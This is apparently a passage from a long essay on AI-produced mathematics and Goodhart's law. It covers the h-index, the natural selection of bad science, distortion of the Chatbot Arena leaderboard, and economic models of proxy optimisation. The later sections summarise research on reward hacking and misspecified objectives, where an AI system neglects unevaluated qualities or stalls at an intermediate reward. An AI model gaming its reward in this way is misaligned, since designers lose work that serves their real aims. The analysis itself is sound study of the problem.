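Koltun and Hafner link the decline to longer author lists. The highly cited physicists averaged 121 coauthors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019, because every member of a large experimental collaboration signs all of its papers. As a remedy, they tested dividing each paper's citations by its number of authors before computing the index, so that 3,000 citations to a paper with 1,000 authors give each of them 3. With that change, the average τ was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019. Very large collaborations don't fully explain the decline, since the ordinary h-index still declined when Koltun and Hafner left out everybody who averaged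 more than 100 coauthors.

The h-index stopped tracking reputation because physicists changed how they worked while the formula stayed the same. Some experiments need thousands of people, so this isn't evidence of gaming. Awards are also an imperfect proxy, and the study didn't cover mathematics. Still, a measure that committees relied on became nearly useless in one field within ten years, and a better formula could have fixed most of the problem.

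### How counting papers can make research worse

The physicists in that study may have done excellent work throughout. Smaldino and McElreath ask whether counting papers can make the research itself worse, as Campbell feared, even when every scientist is honest.

They argue that it can, by a kind of natural selection. Labs that publish more place more of their students in jobs, and those students take their lab's methods with them. Competition for those jobs is intense. Evolutionary biologists newly hired by the French research agency CNRS had 12.5 papers on average in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

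Smaldino and McElreath looked for signs of this in statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. They gathered 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences published between 1960 and 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, and it had not improved over time, although critics had been asking for better-powered studies since 1962. Low-powered studies need less data, so a lab that wants many papers has a reason to tolerate them. But the reviews can't show that selection caused the low power, so the researchers also built a computer model to check whether selection could have this effect.

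The model contains 100 labs. Each has a power W, the chance that it gets a positive result when a hypothesis is true, and an effort e between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work:

- The chance that a lab starts a study in a given time step is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e.
- The chance that a false hypothesis gives a positive result is W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. With W at 0.8 and no replication studies, these rules give the following figures for a careful lab and a careless one.

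| | Careful lab (e = 75) | Careless lab (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started per time step | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Chance that a false hypothesis tests positive | 5% | 67% |
| Papers per time step | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Share of its papers that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless lab publishes almost nine times as many papers. At the end of each time step, the program draws ten labs at random and removes the oldest. It then draws ten again and copies the one with the most accumulated rewards, sometimes with small random changes. Over a million steps with power fixed at 0.8, effort fell and false findings came to make up most of the literature, even though no lab in the model cheats or chooses to lower its standards.

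Replication didn't prevent this. Smaldino and McElreath tried a version in which half of all studies repeated earlier work, and a lab whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from the paper. Effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum, because some careless labs always went undetected.

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes a new version of the model, written from the published description. It gave the same main result but revealed a coding error behind one figure, which shows what happens when labs' tendency to replicate can evolve. In the corrected version, almost all studies become replications for a while because replications are easy to publish, but effort still collapses.

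The model depends heavily on the assumption that negative results go unpublished. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, note that more journals now accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Studies accepted this way report negative results much more often.

Mathematics differs importantly from the model because a proof doesn't come out positive by chance, but mathematicians could still inherit habits in a similar way. If the students of those who prove theorems fastest get the jobs, the habit of writing patiently for newcomers may die out even though everybody approves of it. This is only an analogy, but it would explain how a profession could sincerely value exposition and produce less and less of it.

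### A leaderboard for language models

One of machine-learning researchers' own measures, a public ranking of language models called Chatbot Arena, has also become distorted. It started in 2023, after generative AI appeared, but people at AI companies and the ranking's organisers made the decisions that distorted it, so it is still a fair test of how a research community treats its measures.

A visitor to the site types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores gives the odds that one will beat the other. The purpose is to rank models by how good people find their answers.

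In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of about 2 million of these contests. They found that a few companies could enter many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the lead-up to releasing its Llama 4 models.

Every score is partly luck because it depends on a limited number of votes. A company that publishes its highest score is therefore partly selecting for luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a gap of that size is not unusual. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

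Companies could also train on what visitors typed. OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models whose parameters anyone can download had together received 29.7%. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%. Its win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the extra data did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

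Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They also couldn't see the scores of other companies' private versions, so they don't know how much any company gained. But their experiments show that a model can rise in the ranking without improving in general, or without changing at all.

### What a human proof still guaranteed

The medallists wrote about a different measure. Unlike running a citation ring, solving a famous open problem requires good ideas. Bessis makes this point even though he dislikes the honor code. Proving theorems is so hard for human minds that mathematicians had to build up concepts patiently until the proof made sense, at least to its author. As a result, universities that paid for theorems also got some understanding.

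Hard theorems were usually good evidence of new ideas, with rare exceptions such as the four-colour theorem. The drift in paper counts and the h-index doesn't show that this had changed. Bessis has a better case than Collas on this question.

But this reply shows only that the author understood the proof. Thurston understood his theorems about foliations, and students still left the field. Contempt for exposition harms the people who later try to learn a proof. If nobody gets a job for helping them, a profession can end up with few readers who understand its work, even if most authors understand their own.

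Almost all of Doğan's criticism of institutions still holds. Universities rewarded counts, the counts became worse guides to quality, and mathematicians' own organisations had been warning about this since 2009. A department that hires by the length of a candidate's publication list has weak grounds to complain when a machine can produce a longer list.

Zibrowius's claim that the companies have "just taken our existing culture to its extreme" is less convincing. He describes companies that publish one paper after another that nobody on the team can explain. Under the old culture, someone racing to be first usually had to understand the proof to win. Collas thinks the economics of mathematics were wrong long before AI, but also sees something new in the scale of production and in the party optimising the measure now selling it. If the old rewards were bad, a machine that earns them far faster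 can do more harm, regardless of who set them up.

Zibrowius's evidence about sleepless nights and ruined holidays has another possible explanation. Mathematicians may want to be first because they love solving problems, in which case they haven't mistaken a proxy for the goal.

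## The view that solving problems is an aim in itself and understanding can follow

Gowers loves solving problems and doesn't think he has mistaken a proxy for the goal. His reason for not signing the medallists' declaration goes back to "The Two Cultures of Mathematics", an essay he wrote about 25 years ago. Others doubt that AI companies and mathematicians are severely misaligned for independent reasons. Timothy Nguyen thinks standards of understanding will adapt to machine proofs, as they have before. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, thinks mathematics exists to add to public knowledge, whoever finds it.

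### Gowers's spectrum of aims

Gowers describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value conceptual understanding as a very important means of doing so, to those who mainly want understanding and value problems as a means of reaching it. The medallists' declaration treats the second attitude as the right one. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having people all along the spectrum, and he doesn't want to suggest that a large fraction of mathematicians, including himself, have the "wrong" temperament. He says his own attitude is very similar to the one that Jacob Tsimerman, another mathematician who didn't sign the declaration, described on Twitter.

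In the older essay, Gowers called the two types problem-solvers and theory-builders. According to Vukutu's *The cultures of mathematics education*, his examples were Paul Erdős and the geometer Michael Atiyah. In passages that the University of St Andrews quotes, Gowers explains why different branches of mathematics suit different people. Progress in algebraic number theory often comes from combining a wide range of existing results, so researchers have to know a lot of other people's work. In graph theory, which studies points joined by lines, a newcomer can grasp the basic object immediately.

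Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, also sees no agreement about aims. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), he writes that some of his colleagues want to solve problems, while others think of mathematics as play or poetry, or want to pass on their love of it. His own aims are to produce and understand good mathematics and to produce good mathematicians.

The medallists could reply that a profession's purpose needn't match its members' motives. Hospitals exist to treat patients, for example, even though many surgeons love operating for its own sake. Gowers partly anticipates this reply, since he suspects that most signatories worry more about what mathematicians understand collectively than about what each one understands. A community might need that shared understanding even if half its members only want to solve problems.

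Gowers's spectrum also gives AI companies less support than it first appears to. A mathematician who loves solving problems may want to know the answer, or may want to find it themselves, as people who love crosswords do. A machine can satisfy only the first wish. Problem-solvers could therefore lose more than theory-builders, who at least get new material to interpret.

Gowers's group in Cambridge was trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by working out how people prove them. Language models now prove such theorems without the group's insights, which removed one of the main motivations for the work. Gowers is still interested in how people prove theorems.

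### Building on theorems nobody has digested

In his response in Proofs and Prompts, Nguyen describes how mathematics moved from geometric construction to symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms and then computer-assisted proofs, and he expects AI to be the next step. It may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. He thinks this could even be useful, because it would force mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding.

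Others who have looked at the history agree that standards of understanding can change. Avigad (2023), in *Varieties of Mathematical Understanding*, surveys four developments in discrete geometry that rely on computation, and contrasts the understanding that computation gives with conceptual understanding. Venkatesh (2025), in *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines*, speculates that automation may drastically change the concepts mathematicians use. But Venkatesh also writes that mathematicians and society will have to renegotiate what mathematics is. If so, they can refuse some changes. Nguyen shows that the standards have changed, but that doesn't settle whether they should change to suit whatever machines produce.

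Nguyen's best example is the classification of finite simple groups, which are to symmetry roughly what prime numbers are to multiplication. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, recounts that Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme for the classification in 1972 and declared it complete in 1983. That was premature, because the case of quasithin groups remained unfinished until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith completed it two decades later.

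This history supports Nguyen in one respect. The proof of the classification was missing a case for about 20 years, and Lean would not have accepted it. In that sense, someone who builds on a formally verified machine proof takes less risk than someone who relied on the classification in 1990.

On the other hand, specialists who understood the parts could see that the quasithin case was missing and knew enough of the surrounding mathematics to fill it in. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon could also start on a revised version of the whole proof. A mathematician who wants to revise a machine proof may have no author to ask. Calegari says that, for some fields, OpenAI's October release was like dumping the classification in a group theorist's office in 1970, smudged and scattered "like confetti all over the floor". He wants mathematicians to do for these papers what Gorenstein, Lyons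 and Solomon did for the classification, and universities to reward that work in hiring.

The classification also shows that understanding doesn't always follow by itself. Calegari calls it a huge success that was also a failure, because it cooled interest in the subject. People had proved the theorem themselves, over many years, yet most mathematicians turned to other things once the famous problem was solved. Rich questions were still unanswered, including John Conway's favourite, why the Monster group exists. The Monster is an enormous group that belongs to none of the catalogue's regular families. The classification establishes that it belongs in the catalogue, but doesn't explain why such a group should exist at all.

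### Truth that nobody understands

Nguyen's other argument is more radical. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", since nature is full of things we don't fully understand. If mathematics is valuable for discovering what is true, whether or not we can understand it, then people with Platonist leanings should welcome machines that find and confirm truths. *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era* (Karthik, Sahai and Xue, 2026) describes the division he has in mind, between the view that people invent mathematics by choosing concepts and axioms and the Platonist view that mathematics exists independently of us and we discover it.

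Litt gives an example that counts against valuing truth alone. A computer could repeatedly apply the rules of deduction to the standard axioms of set theory, without regard to what the statements mean, and produce an endless supply of true theorems. It could also produce open problems by conjecturing every mathematical proposition in alphabetical order. Hardly anyone would find this disturbing, or want the output. A Platonist therefore also needs some way to pick out the truths that matter, and Nguyen does write of truths "that we find useful".

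Antieau (2026), in *Fast math/slow math*, goes further and denies that mathematics is a collection of true statements. In his view, it can't be "solved" any more than human experience can. That is a statement of values, and a Platonist can disagree. Litt's computer also doesn't refute the milder claim that some truths are worth having without the reasons. An engineer who knows for certain that a program will never crash can rely on it without reading the proof.

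Nguyen compares the famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once attracted great intellectual effort and large rewards. Anyone can now read their position from a satellite receiver, and nobody mourns the old skill. The comparison works for problems whose answers people just want to use, as a navigator wants to know where the ship is. It works badly for the Navier–Stokes problem if, as the medallists believe, mathematicians mainly wanted to learn how fluids behave while working towards the answer. Nguyen adds that if celebrated problems turn out to be fairly easy for a machine with enough computing power, that is itself a discovery. This is true, although we would learn more about the problems' difficulty than about their subject.

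### Whether unsolved problems need protection

Juhász admits that he too fears for mathematicians' jobs, but thinks his colleagues confuse that fear with the purpose of research. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that they should protect people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, rather than keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working. He imagines cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but refuse because they value running experiments and the understanding they gain from them. He says that keeping AI away from certain problems harms the public if solving them has public value, and if it has none, the public may ask why it pays for the work.

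Juhász is arguing against people who want to ring-fence problems or ban AI-assisted mathematics altogether. The medallists asked for neither, and object to the way companies use problems as benchmarks. His comparison with cancer is also weaker than it looks, because a drug can cure patients even if nobody knows how it works, while a theorem usually helps a hospital only after someone has understood it well enough to adapt it. His own examples of useful mathematics in cancer research are dynamics, partial differential equations and topological data analysis, which are broad sets of methods rather than solutions to single famous problems. Few theorems are as urgent as a cure, so a company could spend some months writing up a proof without harming anyone.

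Juhász partly answers this by assuming that the machine supplies a proof people can read, so that others can study and generalise its techniques. When that assumption holds, his case against a ban is very strong, because the public gets the answer and mathematicians get new ideas.

He also thinks that most solved problems lead to deeper ones, as they always have, but that this now happens faster. The speed worries some of the people affected. After the October release Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist who works on probability, wrote that "Everything has been claimed to be proved", meaning every major open problem he had mentioned in public during his career. He had expected to see a few of them in the list, but "Not all at once." Calegari, who quotes him, is more reassuring. He thinks that even if AI had settled the whole Langlands program, a large set of conjectures linking number theory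 with other fields, it would no more have "solved number theory" than the periodic table solved chemistry. Central problems mark the limits of what mathematicians understand, and solving one gives them new mathematics to explore. After the classification, though, there was plenty to explore but too few people wanted to do it.

In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) is puzzled that nobody celebrated the solution. He reads the medallists as saying that the point is the work of solving a problem rather than the answer, and finds this odd in a field that offers a million dollars for an answer. Mathematicians set the benchmark and never excluded computers. When Grigori Perelman solved another of the Millennium problems in 2002, they published no letter of regret and awarded him a Fields Medal, although he was famously reclusive. Gans also suggests that people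 who benefit from working on a problem can keep working on it after someone else has solved it.

His point about the prize is fair, and resembles Doğan's complaint about what institutions reward. But he is wrong that nobody complained before a solution arrived, since the Leiden group had objected three months earlier to companies using mathematics for publicity. Perelman is also a poor comparison for the medallists' worry, because he understood his own proof and had solved one famous problem, whereas OpenAI released papers on hundreds of problems in one day.

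Working on a problem that has already been solved can still lead to understanding, as it did for Gowers as a child. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which was then still open. He started with cubes, not knowing that Euler had settled that case more than 200 years before. As he reconstructs it, he wrote down the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 and took the differences between neighbours to get 7, 19, 37, 61. Taking differences again gave 12, 18, 24, and a third time gave 6, 6. Through experiments like this, he found that for nth powers the process always ends in the constant n!, which is 6 for cubes. He never proved the theorem, but when he later learned about difference sequences at school, he understood them much better for having played with them.

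He learned a great deal from a solved problem, as Gans would expect. But he was "blissfully ignorant" that it was solved, and a doctoral student today could hardly avoid knowing. Gans concedes that people may need the extra incentive of an open problem. Zibrowius also complains that mathematicians care far more about who proves a theorem first than about later proofs. If universities gave credit for later proofs, Gans's suggestion would be more practical.

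### Whether explanation has to lag behind proof

Doğan questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay bad at explaining them. If it learns to do both, understanding could follow a solution within days.

One reason to expect understanding to lag behind solutions is that companies train their models on results that a program can check, which favours proofs over explanations. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) observes that reinforcement learning judges each step solely by whether the whole attempt succeeds. He thinks this produces "superhuman cleverness" but may miss creativity and higher-level strategy. The October papers fit this expectation, since Calegari finds "some tremendous ideas" in them but calls them "atrociously written". But this doesn't show that the lag must last. Litt advises mathematicians not to build their profession around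 whatever AI currently does badly, because models improve much faster than universities adapt.

Litt also has an answer that doesn't depend on the lag. Even if a machine understood its results, wrote beautiful expositions and asked fundamental new questions, he argues, people would still have to read its output, discuss it and slowly resolve their confusion before they understood it themselves. If they value that understanding, he expects "more need for human mathematicians than ever before".

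OpenAI's stated purposes fit this view. Its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published in September, calls mathematics "a fundamental science" in which discoveries may have a wide range of applications. When it released the October papers, OpenAI said it wanted to push the frontier of human knowledge. It also promised to improve the exposition in future releases and to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major results produced by AI, but gave no sums or dates. Under this plan, the solutions come first and the company then pays people to understand them, which is much better than releasing the papers and leaving them unexamined. But the company decides how many results to release, and its promise doesn't tie that number to the amount people can absorb.

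### Common ground with the medallists

Gowers agrees with the medallists that there is a crisis and says he only wants to offer "a slightly different analysis" of it. He doesn't see himself as part of an opposing camp, and he worries that mathematicians may become bitterly divided. Because readers might suspect his motives, he explains that OpenAI has given him free early access to some models but has never paid him.

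He also belongs to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, nine mathematicians and physicists who advise AI companies on how to release results. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead and accept no payment for the work. The group's website opens with the question of how to support "deep human understanding of mathematics", an aim the medallists share.

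Avigad, who is hopeful about AI, accepts the medallists' central observation that solving problems does not necessarily bring understanding "when we let AI do the work". In response, he proposes that mathematicians use their freedom to choose the problems and judge the solutions, and that they take on harder questions with AI's help.

Litt gave the bleakest account, at a summit on the future of mathematics that OpenAI hosted. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) describes a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls anyway. He doesn't predict this, but he thinks it is plausibly what will happen if academic mathematics fails to adapt. He differs from the medallists mainly in thinking that the basic issue is the technology itself, not how the companies behave, so mathematicians would need a plan even if every company behaved well.

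## When does optimising the measurable part of a goal damage the rest?

The medallists expect the race for solutions to damage understanding, while Nguyen, Juhász and Gans are mostly unworried. Both sides argue from examples, such as the classification of finite simple groups or satellite navigation, and it is hard to tell which example resembles the present case. Economists and AI researchers have studied the general problem with mathematical models. The explicit assumptions in these models make it easier to see what each side has to believe, though the models can't predict what will happen to mathematics.

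### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers paid this way would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In the model, a worker divides effort between task 1, which the employer can measure, and task 2, which the employer can't. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus α for each unit of measured performance. The worker does some of both tasks even without a bonus, since people often enjoy work up to a point. If the employer can measure task 1 without error, the best bonus is

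α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₂ is how much harder one task gets as the worker puts more effort into the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder task 2 gets as the worker does more of it.

Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is ½, the tasks compete and the best bonus is only ½. This could happen if drilling for the test leaves a teacher too tired to lead a discussion. If the ratio is 1, the employer should pay no bonus. If it is −½, each task makes the other easier, and the best bonus rises to 1½. Paying for the measured task then increases effort on both.

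Theorems and understanding used to fit the last case fairly well. A mathematician who understood a subject found it easier to prove theorems about it, so a university that rewarded theorems also encouraged understanding. If mathematicians can get theorems by prompting a machine, time spent understanding one proof may only delay the next. C₁₂ would then change sign, and the same reward that used to be harmless would start to damage understanding.

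Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe an extreme case, in which a homeowner hires a building contractor. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor is equally willing to spend an hour on punctuality or on the unmeasured work, so any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the job is worth nothing to the owner without some of the unmeasured work. The owner should therefore pay a fixed price with no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and easy to check.

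The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption about value. Without it, the owner might be satisfied with a contractor who is rude but always on time.

The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from business. Electronics firms, for example, were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. This fits their theory, but selling components is very different from doing research.

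### Leaving something out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a person gives a machine an incomplete description of what they want. The person cares about L attributes of the world, but the machine's objective, the proxy, includes only J of them (J < L). More of any attribute is better, and each has a minimum possible value. Resources are limited, so lowering one attribute always makes it possible to raise another.

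Under these assumptions, if the machine's optimisation reaches a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase its score, so the optimisation could not have finished.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", because the minimum might be tolerable and the gains elsewhere large. They therefore prove a second theorem, which has two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, the person's welfare falls without limit, whichever attributes the proxy includes.

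The paper's example is a website whose goals are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When it optimises only the first two, total value rises for a while and then falls below its starting point. The same happens with any other pair. Early improvement is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe.

Even if nobody understands a new theorem, mathematicians understand no less than they did before. But a community can lose understanding it already has if experts retire and no students replace them. The medallists' warning about destroying "fertile ground" holds only if there is a loss of this second kind.

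### An illustration with ten units of effort

Suppose a research community has 10 units of effort to divide between results, x, and understanding, y, and maximises only x.

At first, each result (x) requires an equal amount of understanding (y), so y must be at least x. The community therefore has to choose x = 5 and y = 5, even though it doesn't care about y. Gans describes something similar in a university library in the 1980s. A student fetching one book had to walk past the books around it, and often found something more useful. Online search lets students find a book without passing the others.

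A machine that can prove theorems without anyone understanding them might remove this requirement. All 10 units would then go to results, and if the budget grew to 40, all 40 would too.

How bad this is depends on how one values results (x) and understanding (y). One possible measure is √x + √y, in which each has value without the other, with diminishing returns. Another is √(xy), which is zero if either is missing.

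| | x | y | √x + √y | √(xy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results require understanding, budget 10 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 5 |
| No such requirement, budget 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 0 |
| No such requirement, budget 40 | 40 | 0 | 6.32 | 0 |

With √x + √y, losing the requirement does harm at first, but a larger budget can make up for it. The community breaks even at a budget of 20, and at 40 it is better off than it was originally. With √(xy), no budget is large enough to make up for the loss.

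The dispute is therefore about whether results have value without understanding. Nguyen thinks some do. Cohn's low opinion of impenetrable solutions is much closer to √(xy), which is zero when either x or y is zero, and so is Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor example. Both sides can agree about what AI companies are doing and still disagree about whether it is harmful. They may also both be right about different theorems, since some have practical uses of their own and others offer little beyond the ideas in their proofs.

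Even on the generous measure, ignoring understanding is wasteful. Splitting a budget of 40 equally would give √20 + √20 = 8.94 instead of √40 = 6.32. Someone could therefore welcome the machine's results and still think the companies are using their resources badly.

### Partial neglect and its consequences

Few people or models are driven only by the measured part of a goal. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI systems and use a number λ, between 0 and 1, to represent how far the reward signal, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the system's behaviour. If the designer gives a quality the weight w and the evaluation rewards it with weight r, the system acts as though the quality's weight were λr + (1 − λ)w. For a quality that nobody evaluates, r is 0, so the weight is only (1 − λ)w.

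They prove that any such system puts too little effort into the unevaluated qualities and too much into at least some of the others, and they call this inevitable. The resulting loss can still be small. If all the weights in the illustration are 1 and λ is ½, results have an effective weight of 1 and understanding has ½, so the system maximises √x + ½√y. With a budget of 10, it chooses x = 8 and y = 2. The community's value, √x + √y, is then 4.24, about 5% below the best possible 4.47.

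In other settings, a small error in the objective is enough to ruin the outcome. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stop at an intermediate goal or continue to a final one. The final goal gives a large reward, M, but after reaching it the agent must wait a very long time before it can earn anything more. Suppose the designer mistakenly adds a reward of M/20 for each step spent at the intermediate goal. If M is 100 and the wait lasts 1,000 steps, the agent earns about 0.1 per step by pursuing the final goal and 5 per step by staying at the intermediate one, so it never moves on.

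This resembles the medallists' complaint that solving problems is "only a tool". Deep understanding of a subject may take decades, while solved problems bring steady credit, so a researcher who maximises average credit has reason to keep solving problems. Gowers would object that for many mathematicians solving problems is a goal in itself, in which case rewarding it is not a mistake.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

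In the models so far, the measure is a poor guide from the start. For generations, though, famous solutions were good evidence of new ideas. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a good measure can stop working.

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest score also selects for error. Suppose a committee awards a fellowship to whoever proved the most theorems last year. The winner is probably talented, but probably also lucky in their choice of problems. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI, shows that with simple random error, a fixed share of the winner's apparent lead is real. If talent and luck vary equally, that share is one half. This failure is unavoidable but mild, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that standard statistics can correct for it by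 assuming that a high score overstates the candidate's ability.

Optimising a measure does more damage when very large errors in the measure are fairly common. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that, depending on how often such errors occur, optimising the measure further may be useless or may make things worse. For example, if a few weak applicants each listed hundreds of machine-written papers, a committee that considered only the longest lists could do worse than one that drew names at random.

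Extremal failure occurs when optimisation reaches conditions in which the earlier relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, whose relationship to height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Measurements near the ground, however careful, wouldn't reveal this change. The medallists' argument about solved conjectures concerns this kind of failure. Mathematicians learned from watching people solve problems that solutions bring insight, and machines may work under different conditions.

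Causal failure happens when someone changes the measure directly, without changing what used to produce it. Doctoral students who understand their subject tend to solve more problems. A supervisor who gives students AI-generated solutions will raise the number of solved problems, but the students will understand no more than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers need more words, but a model doesn't become more informative just by learning to write longer answers.

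In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, somebody with different aims exploits the measure. The entry on the law at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives the example of researchers who split one paper into three to win promotion. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own rating.

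These variants need different remedies. A committee can correct for luck with better statistics, and can deter cheating by checking papers or punishing offenders. Neither remedy helps with an extremal failure, because nobody has cheated and past data come from different conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of risks from AI, concludes that designers need to test a proxy under the pressure it will face in use. Nobody could have tested solved conjectures as a proxy in this way before machines could solve them.

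A measure can fail in any of these ways without harming the goal, as with the h-index in physics. An extremal failure would therefore support the medallists' claim that a solution no longer guarantees insight, but it would not show that mathematics is losing insight it would otherwise have had.

### When a proxy does no harm

A proxy is safe to optimise if it covers everything anyone wants, as when the task is to factor a large number. Wang and Huang accept that their result fails when the evaluation covers every quality, and they mention that this is technically possible in formal verification. In mathematics, it would require that people want only correctness, which the medallists deny. Wang and Huang also note that effort on a measured quality can improve an unmeasured one. For example, readers would benefit if a model trained to find correct proofs also learned to organise them clearly,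 even though nobody had rewarded clarity.

In other cases a proxy that leaves something out can still be harmless, for reasons that the simple models omit.

The illustration involves a single choice, but a theorem proved this year will still be there next year. If the community spends its 10 units of effort on results in the first year and on understanding them in the second, it ends with x = 10 and y = 10, the same as if it had divided its effort equally in both years. The order makes no difference, provided that old results are as easy to understand as new ones and that people eventually turn to them. If machines produce 40 units of results a year and people can understand only 10, the backlog grows by 30 units every year. That isn't necessarily harmful, since mathematicians can ignore most of the backlog, but they need some way to tell which results are worth the effort.

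People can also revise a proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person who keeps changing the machine's objective can guarantee steady improvement. At each stage, the person includes the attributes where a small increase would add the most value for the resources it requires. If a community had results x = 9 and understanding y = 1, and valued them by √x + √y, a small increase in understanding would be worth three times as much as the same increase in results, so understanding should become the target for a while.

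This remedy requires that the machine waste no resources and change the world slowly enough for people to react. An AI company can now release hundreds of results in a day, while a university may take a year to fill one post. The person setting the objective must also be able to see how much understanding there is and ask for more of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell limit how many attributes the person can put in the objective, but not which ones. In mathematics, understanding is missing from the objective mainly because nobody has a good way to check it, so the community can't simply swap it in for another attribute.

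The other remedy they analyse is to prevent the machine from affecting anything outside its objective, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. They admit that this is difficult when the list of things to protect is long and partly unknown.

Finally, the illustration ignores the possibility that the machines' budget is separate from the community's, which is probably its most important gap. A company that buys more computing power doesn't automatically take hours away from mathematicians. Suppose machines contribute 40 units of results while people spend all 10 of their own units of effort on understanding. Then x = 40 and y = 10, which gives 9.49 for √x + √y and 20 for √(xy), both far higher than in the original balanced community. Even someone who thinks results are worthless without understanding should prefer this outcome.

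Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that when an employer can separate tasks, it should give the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure ones to another, with weak incentives. The strong incentives then can't draw effort away from the hard-to-measure work. They warn that some tasks can't be separated. For example, a worker who makes a product also determines its quality. It may be equally hard to separate proving from understanding if people learn a subject mainly by trying to prove things.

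The companies' work can therefore do harm only if it affects the people who produce understanding. It could draw them into producing results instead, through the funding and jobs that worry the Leiden group. It could also discourage them, as Thurston's theorems discouraged students of foliations without taking up their time. If nobody were left to work on understanding, the outcome would again be x = 40 and y = 0.

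The number of people who would have to leave before the community was worse off depends on how we combine results and understanding into one value. By √(xy), the community would still be ahead with just 1 unit of understanding, since √40 is about 6.32 and the original value was 5. But under √(xy), a great many results can make up for very little understanding. Someone who counts only the results that people understand would use the smaller of x and y, and by that measure the value falls from 5 to 1. We can't tell from the formulas which measure is right, so a precise-looking answer would be misleading.

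### Evidence that would tell the cases apart

The models do suggest measuring how mathematicians spend their time to find out whether results and understanding now compete for effort. Researchers could compare fields in which AI has settled many problems with fields in which it has settled few, and count the surveys, lecture courses and new doctoral students in each. A decline in the fields with many solutions would support the medallists' view. OpenAI's October release may allow such a comparison, because the AI model failed on most of the problems it tried. The areas around the unsolved problems could show roughly what would have happened without the AI solutions, but the problems that a model can solve may differ from the others in ways that also affect how many people work on them.

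One could test whether results have value without understanding by tracking how people use machine-proved theorems. Some later papers and programs will use only a theorem's statement, while others will use its method, which somebody must first have understood. If useful work often relies on the statement alone, √x + √y is the better description, but if theorems mostly go unused until someone has explained them, √(xy) is closer.

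We can test the hope that understanding can follow later by measuring the time between a proof's release and the first account of it that a lecturer could teach from. If this delay shrinks, or if mathematicians quickly find the important results among the rest, unread papers matter less. It would be a bad sign if the delay grew for the results that specialists consider most important.

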